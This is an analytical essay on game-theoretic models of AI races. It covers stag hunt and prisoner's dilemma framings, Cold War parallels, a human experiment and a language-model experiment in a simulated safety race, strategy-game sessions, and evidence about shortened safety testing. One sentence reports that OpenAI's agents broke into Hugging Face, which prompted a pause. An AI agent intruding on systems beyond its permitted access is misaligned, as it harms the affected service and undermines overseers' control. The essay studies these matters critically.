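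Talk of a race could create one by reducing trust. In the stag hunt above, if a country gets 0 for holding back alone, it holds back if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. Suppose China is 60 percent sure that the United States will hold back, and then hears a senior official say that the United States can't pause. If China's confidence falls to 40 percent, its best choice is to race. American officials then see China racing and conclude that the official was right.

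Race talk could also change what the rival thinks it can win. If American officials keep saying that AI will decide who dominates the world, Chinese officials may come to believe it. If they then value racing alone at 4 instead of 2, they will believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and American reassurance will no longer help.

Neither mechanism works if both governments already see the game as a prisoner's dilemma, because both would then race whatever anyone said. People who think rhetoric causes races therefore assume, usually without saying so, that mutual restraint is still possible.

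Showing that this has happened is much harder. The clearest evidence would be Chinese officials citing American statements as their reason for deciding to race for AGI. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. Rivals also discount what politicians say for domestic audiences, and Washington gave Beijing some reason to do so by offering talks eight days after the "we can't pause" statement. China probably learns more about American intentions from chip controls than from speeches.

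Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) draws two historical parallels. In the first, the physicist Leo Szilárd feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb and helped to persuade the American government to start its own project. German leaders decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Americans didn't know this and kept racing for years against a rival that had largely dropped out. The second is the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed in the gap while working on nuclear strategy at RAND and learned only in 1961 that the Soviet lead did not exist.

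Szilárd's fear was reasonable when he acted on it. German chemists had discovered fission in late 1938, and Germany did start a weapons project. The worse mistake was continuing the Manhattan Project after November 1944, when Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project's managers had begun it because of a rival, but had no plan to stop once that rival was gone. The commission that called for a new Manhattan Project in 2024 chose a precedent with this problem.

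The belief in a missile gap was wrong from the beginning, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had an interest in holding it. Satellite photographs helped correct the error. This case supports Wagman as much as it supports Belfield, because the United States could find out that it was ahead without trusting the Soviet Union.

### Real competition and misplaced trust

Governments have also made mistakes in the other direction. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but included no inspections, then secretly expanded its own programme for years. The Americans had misjudged their rival badly. The Soviets never used these weapons against the United States, and the best-known victims were more than 60 Soviet citizens who died after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979.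 The mistake was less dangerous for the United States partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

A country that wrongly trusted a rival over AGI might have no such protection. In the stag hunt where holding back alone is worth −3, a country that holds back while its rival races does 4 points worse than if it had raced. A country that races while its rival holds back does only 1 point worse than if it had also held back. Because the first mistake loses four times as many points, holding back requires 80 percent confidence that the rival will do the same. A government can therefore reasonably demand strong evidence before it stops, even if it thinks its rival is probably not racing.

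The critics of the race narrative accept that competition exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including a contest for talented researchers and China's declared aim of leading the world in AI. The United States and China are both developing military AI, and the chip controls show that Washington is willing to hold China back. Even if no one ever builds AGI, a country that ignored this competition could lose its best researchers, its market for chips or a war over Taiwan.

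But competing in these areas doesn't require a country to take risks with its most powerful models. The United States can recruit scientists and buy drones while making its companies test those models thoroughly. It can also give up some of its lead to be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to compete fiercely, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of that lead for safety work if necessary. The leader in the 2013 model behaves similarly, taking more precautions when its lead is larger.

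Trump has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the government treats every precaution as a threat to its lead, it will never give up any of that lead for safety, and the United States could win the race without becoming any safer from its own AI.

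## How do people and AI models behave in race experiments?

The models in earlier sections assume that competitors calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well. People don't always do either, as Flood and Dresher found in 1950 when their two colleagues did not always defect over a hundred rounds. In the summer of 2026, researchers published two experiments that put people, and then AI models, into the same simplified AI race.

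### An online race for small stakes

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the rest ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people. Half were women, 44 percent were South African, and their average age was in the late twenties. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

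Each participant ran a company that raced against another participant's company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so nobody could plan for the last round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

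Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback:

$$\text{risk} = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{number of Unsafe choices}}{\text{number of rounds}}$$

The maximum risk of a setback, *p*<sub>max</sub>, was 10, 60 or 90 percent. At the 60 percent level, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of ten had a 36 percent risk. Only a winner or a tied player faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A loser kept its earnings from the rounds, no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

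### What changed people's choices

Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels. This is surprising because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 units each at the 60 percent level and only 7 at the 90 percent level, compared with 59 for two players who always chose Safe.

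The researchers added the 10 percent level later, after a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. People did choose Unsafe more often there, 64 percent of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this.) The gap is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also ran the three levels on different dates, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group at the 10 percent level and 23 percent at the 60 percent level. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels are no longer statistically significant.

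Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which they had not predicted in advance. The table converts their regression results into percentages, for a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time:

| Situation | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 70% |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 55% |
| The player is one step further ahead | 52% |
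| The player is one step further ahead, and both have just chosen Safe | 43% |

The response to the rival is the most convincing result, and it resembles the tit-for-tat play that other researchers often see in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But the size of the effect depends on the method. Domingos and Han preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair of players its own baseline. With that type of analysis, the effect is about half as large as in the comparable regression and narrowly misses statistical significance.

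The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only in some situations, most clearly when both players had just chosen Safe. Even that result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Across all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this could be chance. Choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead, so the leaders will include many habitual risk-takers, which could hide a real fear of falling behind. Giving some players a random head start would separate the two effects. The idea is still plausible, because people in several earlier contest experiments took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

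The experiment shows how people respond to incentives that the researchers chose, with a couple of pounds at stake. It can't show that companies or states face those incentives. It also can't show that competition made the participants less careful, because there was no comparison group without a rival. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 race model harms everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the experiment, makes the general point that researchers need to establish such effects in the setting they are assessing.

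### Four strategies, and a reward for losing

To explain the results, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, like those Han and colleagues had used before, in which players imitate successful strategies. The model has four strategies. One is to always play Safe, and another is to always play Unsafe. "Conditionally Safe" starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, while "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" starts with Unsafe and then does the same.

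When players nearly always imitate whoever earns more, the winning strategy changes with the risk. Always Unsafe wins at 10 percent, the copier that starts with Unsafe wins at 60 percent, and the copier that starts with Safe wins at 90 percent. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model and give its predicted rates of Unsafe play:

| Maximum risk | Model with strong imitation | People |
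|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model comes much closer to people's behaviour if its players imitate almost at random. In the best-fitting version, a player that compares its strategy with one earning 50 units more switches only 62 percent of the time. But this better fit is a weak test of the four strategies, because an equal mixture of them plays Unsafe exactly half the time. With enough randomness, the model will therefore predict near 50 percent Unsafe play at every risk level, which isn't far from what people did.

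The model also shows that a player can sometimes do better by losing on purpose. Suppose a player at the 90 percent level faces a rival who always chooses Unsafe. The player can expect about 7 units if it matches the rival in every round. If it instead chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on, it stays half a step behind and loses the race, but keeps about 17 units with no risk. This plan would make no sense in a race where the winner's accident could also kill the loser.

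### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, choosing Safe or Unsafe after reading a description of the race so far. The researchers compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment, and checked which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice.

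| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | How far ahead or behind it was |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | The risk level, for two of the three |

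Average rates of choosing Unsafe leave out many differences in behavior. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices were only weakly related to the rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Gemini 3 Flash's Unsafe rate fell from 100 percent to 54 percent between the same two levels, a much larger drop than people's.

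People also varied more in how they played. A clustering program sorted most of the races into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. An AI model that matched the human average would therefore still be a poor substitute for a sample of people.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers changed the description of the company's executive from the lowest of six levels of appetite for risk to the highest, Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk, as measured by gambles, predicted almost nothing. The two aren't equivalent, because the prompt works as an instruction, while the gambles measured something about the person. Still, a model's behaviour in a simulated race may reflect the prompt more than the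 model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and gave the right expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. In another test, its choices changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters and told a different story about the same game. None of the seven models in the table took the comprehension test, so GPT-5-nano's low rate could reflect caution, confusion or a reaction to the word "Unsafe".

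With more than two players, the researchers tested only the two OpenAI models:

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither AI model became steadily less careful as players were added to the race. By contrast, in Han and colleagues' evolutionary models, adding teams makes unsafe racing a problem over a wider range of risks. The experiment is a poor test of that prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of AI model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

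GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the prompt gave the executive a strong appetite for risk, the model instead chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that most of the leaders had gotten ahead by choosing Unsafe, a complication also present in the human data.

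### Exercises with people who know the field

Strategy exercises give players far more freedom. They can negotiate, spy, nationalise a company or blockade Taiwan. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, teams take up to two policy actions and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A human facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

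Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 10 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training for such work. So the players knew more about AI than the public does, but many were students, and few would have made decisions like these in real life.

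In almost every session, the facilitator offered teams the chance to delay when they were ready to deploy the most advanced AI in the game. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many of the players knew the dangers well and had spent the session discussing them. Some groups paused development earlier in the game, which the facilitators thought often led to better outcomes.

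One possible explanation is that competition overwhelmed the players' caution. Another is that teams often reached this point on the final turn, when a delay might have left them with no victory at all. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, they had no future to protect. The rules could have encouraged several of the other recurring patterns too:

| What often happened | What in the game may have encouraged it |
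|---|---|
| Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but neglected it themselves | Companies could hide their research and had their own conditions for victory |
| Governments reacted too late | The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early |
| The side that was behind attacked the leader near the end | The contest was implicitly zero-sum, so one side's win was the other's loss |
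| Someone broke an agreement to slow down | The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply |
| American companies resisted nationalisation more successfully than Chinese ones | Facilitators made the US government pass extra checks |

The losing side's attacks resemble the sabotage that MAIM's proponents expect, although in these sessions the prospect of attack had not deterred the leader. The attacks made the facilitators much more worried about war. But nearly all the players were European or American, including those who played China, so the sessions mostly show what Europeans and Americans think a losing government would do.

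The analysis also relies heavily on memory. The three facilitators, who had designed and run the game and compared notes over the years, wrote the paper with a fourth colleague who led them through their recollections. They had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most patterns with words like "often" or "quite a few" instead of counts, but they are open about these limits. Their sessions are most useful for finding moves that simple models leave out, such as American companies agreeing to build autonomous weapons in exchange for favourable policy.

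### Does competition shorten safety testing?

Evidence from real companies avoids the problem of invented incentives, but it is much harder to interpret. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can, in theory, either speed up or delay a product's release. The advantage of being first can make companies release too early, but a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' experience.

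The most direct evidence that competition shortens testing comes from a Financial Times investigation in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and people involved said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the investigation drew on eight people familiar with the matter. That is a good number of sources for a news story, but they described only one company, and a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

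METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. That is about 20 business days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice calls appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. So testing periods did not shrink steadily. But GPT-5 may have been an exception, since its access period was apparently the longest documented for any recent model in that compilation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by July 2026, some testers again said they were getting days instead of weeks.

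Factors other than rivalry could also explain why outside testers get less time. The testers who spoke to Axios also complained about the cost of computing power and about having to share limited access to a model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said many of these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Companies may also release smaller updates more often, which leaves less time to test each one, although competition could be the reason for the frequent releases. Outside testing is also only part of a company's safety work, so a company could give METR less time while doing more testing itself.

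Companies can also slow down in the middle of a race, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in had forced the pause, so the case is weak evidence of how careful a company will be before an accident.

Comparisons with other industries are mostly suggestive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied the views of 272 experts. One expert recalled car and chemical companies that had sold products they knew to be harmful, and suspected that the pressure to do so would be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. This is an informed opinion, but the examples may not show the effect of competition, since a company without competitors can also hide that its product is dangerous. The study also mentions an opposing pressure,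 developers' desire to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the backlash that would follow.

A better study would check whether a company did less testing on models it released just after a rival's launch than on models it released at quieter times. Researchers would need the testing dates for every model, including the ones nobody complained about.

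## Why did some models spread further than their evidence?

*Racing to the Precipice* was more than ten years old when Domingos and Han recruited their first participants in June 2024. By then, a best-selling book had presented its argument and researchers at AI companies knew it, but the model still had no supporting data. Game theory spread in a similar way during the Cold War, and historians disagree about whether it guided nuclear strategy or only gave it authority.

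### How game theory gained its authority

Paul Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* follows game theory from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 treatise to its revival in economics in the 1980s. Weintraub explains in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (2016), a review of Erickson's book and a related one, that the military took up the theory early. In 1945 the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had directed a wartime panel of applied mathematicians, proposed an index of "military worth" to measure the gains and losses from an operation. He referred readers to the 1944 treatise for a similar idea, a numerical theory of utility. RAND followed the model of Weaver's panel, and its chief mathematician, John Williams, steered his staff towards games about air warfare, such as duels and fighters pursuing bombers.

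Money also helped game theory spread. The US Navy funded mathematicians at Princeton, where Nash and other young game theorists worked, and around 1950 the Ford Foundation gave RAND a couple of million dollars that supported behavioural science. Erickson thinks the theory spread partly because it was a loose collection of metaphors, notations and techniques, so each field could take what it wanted, as biologists did when they dropped the assumption of rational players.

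At RAND, early enthusiasm for game theory faded quickly. Dalkey (1964) recalled in *Games and Simulations* that work on military applications had "died down to a trickle". Even quite simple games proved too hard to solve. The theory also worked best when one side's gain was the other's loss, but both sides can lose a nuclear war.

RAND's political war games had a similar history. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians' version failed because they couldn't turn human behaviour into useful numbers for a payoff table. RAND's social scientists responded with their own game, which universities and the State Department adopted.

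### Did it guide nuclear strategy?

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, called it a myth that strategists derived their conclusions from game theory, though many historians have written as if they did. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated in 1965 that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, and that the pages discussing any concept from game theory "could be counted on one hand". A 1971 survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Anatol Rapoport, a peace activist, invented the chicken matrix in 1965, when most of the main ideas of nuclear strategy already existed, although one leading history attributes it to early analysts.

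O'Neill also checked the citations that supposedly showed game theory's importance. Some were about war games, which involve role-playing and need no equations, or about tactical problems such as searching for submarines. Others used poker as a metaphor, or merely explained what game theory was. Several drew a payoff table but assumed a probability for each of the enemy's moves, which is ordinary decision theory. In a game-theoretic model, the enemy's behaviour must follow from its own incentives. By this standard, calculating how sure one country must be of another's restraint models only one side of the game.

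Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace* (2017) gives a different account, in which game models "found wide currency" among strategic analysts and provoked a backlash from Morgenstern and Rapoport, among others. O'Neill reads Rapoport's complaint more narrowly, as a claim that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that abstract reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas. If so, the theory could have influenced strategists who never used it.

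S. M. Amadae gives game theory a much larger role. In *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), Amadae argues that Schelling used a prisoner's dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction. The chapter *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015) adds that this choice undermined his conclusion. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation achieves nothing, so a threat to retaliate is as hard to believe as a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Strategists who accepted this reasoning wanted to be able to fight and prevail at every level of a nuclear war. President Carter, who had hoped for disarmament, made this aim official policy in 1980. Amadae attributes Carter's change of position to James Schlesinger's doctrine. Schlesinger had been defence secretary when President Nixon signed a similar directive in 1974.

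This history shows a doctrine passing from one administration to another. It is weaker evidence that the prisoner's dilemma produced the doctrine, because a general can want a military advantage without knowing any game theory. Amadae also says that weapons able to survive a first strike, together with the first arms limitation agreement, had "resolved any trace of a Prisoner's Dilemma" years earlier. If so, the officials of 1980 were following the logic of the prisoner's dilemma when it no longer described their countries' situation.

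O'Neill and Amadae disagree partly because they count different things. O'Neill looks for models with stated assumptions and a derived best strategy, and finds very few, while Amadae looks for a way of thinking. Both findings can be true if strategists mostly used game theory as a vocabulary, and O'Neill's evidence makes it unlikely that they did much more with it.

### Who carried the models into AI?

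Many readers probably met the race model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which summarised it in a box headed "A risk-race to the bottom". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI the following year, recommended the book on Twitter. Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) popularised the broader idea of coordination failure. It began with the prisoner's dilemma, then gave examples such as polluted fish farms and arms races, and called the force behind them all Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Readers could come away convinced that competition destroys things everyone values without learning how a prisoner's dilemma differs from a stag hunt.

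Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), published by the Future of Humanity Institute, made race dynamics a topic for a new field, and textbooks later covered it. *The AI Safety Book*, by Hendrycks, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why AI races might continue, but a student could easily remember this possible explanation as an established one.

The ideas also spread as people changed jobs. Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he joined OpenAI, where he co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between companies. His co-author Amanda Askell later moved to Anthropic, and Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung went from AI governance research at Oxford to OpenAI, and then to the British government's AI Security Institute. These moves gave the models a route into companies and government, but they aren't evidence that the models affected any decision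 there.

### What citation counts miss

The prisoner's dilemma has by far the largest literature. Northcott and Alexandrova counted almost 16,000 articles about it in the journal archive JSTOR between 1960 and 2015, including 4,400 in the last ten of those years. But they had trouble finding serious attempts to explain real events with it. In biology, where game theorists often claim success, a 2002 review accepted only one natural example as convincing, which involved a virus.

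A count of citations for the AI models would have similar problems. It would include critics of racing, such as Rendall and colleagues, and miss readers who learned the race model from *Superintelligence* and cited only the book. It would also miss any influence on documents that cite nothing, such as OpenAI's charter. Some of the later work on the evolutionary models comes from the original researchers, since Han co-wrote both 2026 experiments as well as the earlier papers. Sorting the citations as O'Neill did, by whether each author used the model or only mentioned it, would be more informative than the total.

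### Five cases compared

The scores below are judgments, and "evidence" means evidence about AI companies or states.

| | Simple | Memorable name | Surprising result | Ready policy lesson | Well-placed authors | Evidence | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 race model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little | Wide among researchers |
| Prisoner's dilemma label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for both sides | Not needed | Very little | Very wide |
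| Unilateralist's curse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few cases | Moderate |
| MAIM | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weak precedents | Wide within two years |
| Evolutionary race models | No | No | Partly | Depends on unknown risks | Partly | One mixed experiment | Narrow |

The evolutionary models are the only ones in the table that inspired a purpose-built experiment with people, yet they have the narrowest uptake. The experiment didn't support them very well, since the best-fitting version had players copying one another almost at random. Their policy advice is also harder to use, because whether they favor regulation depends on the chance of a setback, the speed gained by cutting corners and the length of the race.

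MAIM spread fastest, partly because a former head of Google co-wrote it and its name recalls MAD. Its policy advice was also specific enough for an advocacy group to send to Congress or for a critic to attack.

Five cases are too few to show which of these features mattered. The four ideas that spread share most of them, and the evolutionary models lack most of them, so almost any feature could explain the difference. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows which ideas succeeded, and may find their names more memorable as a result. A fairer test would have people score every AI strategy model published before, say, 2020 without knowing their citation counts. Another would track how widely the correction by Emery-Xu and colleagues spreads, since it covers the same subject as the 2013 model with more realistic assumptions and a much less catchy title.

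### Four possible reasons

Perhaps the models spread because they were useful. This is largely true for researchers, since the 2013 model gave later authors a set of assumptions to change. Northcott and Alexandrova grant that the prisoner's dilemma has similarly helped set research agendas. But they think it didn't even help generate ideas about the trench truces, because it drew attention away from how truces began and how soldiers dealt with small breaches. The label can also distract people in AI, where those debating whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can easily overlook how much danger a second racer adds.

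The models may also have spread because there was no data to test them against. Dalkey thought that game-theoretic conclusions about war could only be hypotheses, because real wars were too rare to test them. His example shows how easily an untested model's conclusion can change. In a simple game of nuclear war, each country aims at the other's weapons or cities. If both aim at weapons, they come out about even. If only one aims at cities, it wins and the other suffers a catastrophe. If both aim at cities, both suffer a catastrophe. Aiming at cities is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so the game ends in mutual destruction.

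Dalkey then assumed that each country worries more about further damage as it approaches a catastrophic level, and let each divide its forces between the two kinds of target. His symmetrical example now has an equilibrium in which both countries send 37.5 percent of their forces against weapons and neither suffers a catastrophe. Both versions of the game sound reasonable, and only a nuclear war could have shown which was closer to the truth. The lack of data probably explains why people considered toy models at all, both then and in AI. It doesn't explain why some spread further than others, because all the models lacked data.

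The prisoner's dilemma has two policy lessons: a player should race if nothing binds its rival, and should welcome an enforceable rule that binds both. Self-interest would explain why a company or government repeats the first lesson but opposes such rules. The lobbying against mandatory audits that Bores attributed to OpenAI fits this pattern, as does Trump's opposition to global AI rules, although OpenAI and Trump could each have had other objections to the particular rules.

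Critics can also have an interest in exaggerating a model's influence. O'Neill observed that opponents of nuclear strategy attacked both it and game theory as abstract and unhistorical, while the strategy's supporters embraced deductive analysis. The myth that nuclear strategy came from game theory therefore suited both camps. In AI, too, the people who attribute prisoner's dilemma reasoning to American officials are mostly critics.

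Finally, people might have reasoned this way without any models. Northcott and Alexandrova retell a story that a British soldier wrote during the First World War. The high command orders a raid to get a prisoner or a corpse, so a soldier visits the German trench with a stray dog and offers the dog and some money to anyone willing to be captured. The Germans refuse, but offer to hand over a man who has just died if the British call off the raid and bury him decently. The writer clearly understood both the incentives and a way around them, decades before anyone at RAND drew the matrix. Nicholson's railway memorandum of 1903 is another example.

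This is the best explanation for why the basic argument spread that a country must race because its rival will. It is a much weaker explanation for the spread of the surprising results. Few people would have guessed without a model that teams can be safer when they know less about their own strength, or that a group of people who are each right 95 percent of the time could be almost certain to make a harmful release. For these ideas, the authors' reputations and a good name for the idea probably mattered more. The documented users of these ideas are also mostly researchers, whereas officials who invoke a race have not needed to cite a paper.

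### Credible worlds and fables

Should anyone have believed these models without data? Economists have faced this question for a long time. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, approached it through George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price *p*, owners sell only cars that are worth *p* or less to them, so if quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the average car on sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth

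$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75p,$$

which is less than the price. No cars change hands at any price, although every one of them is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Sugden noticed that a paper built on a toy model makes three claims: that a pattern exists in the real world, that a certain cause operates there, and that the cause produces the pattern. The model supports only the third. Akerlof offered no data on used-car prices and no evidence that owners know more than buyers. Similarly, *Racing to the Precipice* can support the claim that hostile competition would reduce safety, but it can't show whether companies are cutting their precautions or whether they regard a rival's success as a disaster.

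In Sugden's account, a model describes an imaginary world, and readers infer something about the real one if the imaginary world is believable. FutureLearn quotes him comparing models to realistic novels, whose characters never existed but could have. A model's assumptions must also "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world". By this test, it is believable that a lagging team would skimp on safety, but less believable that the tiniest lead would guarantee victory. Sugden later regretted calling the approach of Akerlof and Schelling "clearly realist", but still defended credible worlds as an account of much scientific practice.

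How believable a model seems is a less reliable guide to its accuracy for AGI than for used cars. Most people have bought things from sellers who knew more than they did, but nobody has seen a race to superintelligence. Readers are therefore likely to judge a model of such a race by its resemblance to something they know, such as the nuclear arms race. MAIM may seem believable partly for this reason, although its proponents call the comparison with MAD only a teaching aid.

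The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2026) writes that he never regarded a model as a description of the world or as something anyone could test, and that in the early 1990s he began to see economic models as fables. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is economic theory simply absurd?* (2006), he says that a good model can have enormous influence on the real world "by influencing culture", without giving advice or predicting anything. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006), he asks whether theorists have the right to offer advice at all.

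The fable view explains the prisoner's dilemma's popularity fairly well, because the game has always come with a story. According to Northcott and Alexandrova, RAND's first version was about Tosca and Scarpia, who double-cross each other in Puccini's opera. They agree with the historian Mary Morgan that the story is part of the explanation, because readers can't tell from the numbers alone which real situations count as examples.

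But a fable is a poor basis for policy. In *Models in Economics*, Ingrao questions how economics can claim to be a hard science while treating its models as fictional narratives. The same objection applies to AI. If the result about knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* is a fable, researchers can take it as a reminder that openness may have downsides, but a laboratory can't use it to justify keeping its progress secret.

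### How a condition gets lost

In *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020), Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer uses the term "chameleon" for a model with doubtful assumptions whose conclusions people apply to the real economy without enough criticism. They treat the model as fact when they want to use it, but as a fable when someone challenges it. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes an earlier version of Pfleiderer's paper on how this happens. A theorist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Others shorten this to "Q shows that X", and soon some people take X to be plausible. If a sceptic then questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X should stand until someone refutes it with data.

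The first steps toward a chameleon model are easy to find in AI strategy. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* left out the exceptions to its warning about information, and a LessWrong reader looked forward to using that warning in arguments about MIRI's secrecy. The title of RAND's 2025 report names only one of the two games its model can produce. Neither is a full chameleon, because both papers state their conditions in the text, but a busy reader may see only the title or abstract.

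Pfleiderer also warns against "theoretical cherry picking", or choosing assumptions because they lead to the desired conclusion. Toy models make this easy. With a low shared cost *c*, the RAND model supports an adviser who thinks talks without enforcement are pointless, and with a high *c* it supports one who wants to build trust. Both advisers can show correct algebra, but their conclusions depend on the value of *c*, which neither can measure.

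Pfleiderer wants economists to filter models by checking their assumptions against what is already known about the world before taking their conclusions seriously. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test doubtful models rigorously against data wherever possible instead of rejecting them in advance. This is good advice in macroeconomics, where they describe a method for such tests, but there will be no comparable data on an AGI race until one happens. A filter is therefore more useful for judging whole models of AI races, although researchers can test individual assumptions, such as whether companies shorten their testing when a rival launches an AI system.

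### Did explicit assumptions help?

The best defence of toy models is that people can find their mistakes, because the assumptions are explicit. The 2013 model assumed that the highest score always wins, so Emery-Xu and colleagues could replace that assumption with luck and show that openness is often safe. The RAND model assumed that a second racer adds no danger, so anyone can add a term for that danger and see the game turn into chicken or harmony. Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is much harder to check because it contains no payoffs, so a critic must first guess which game he means.

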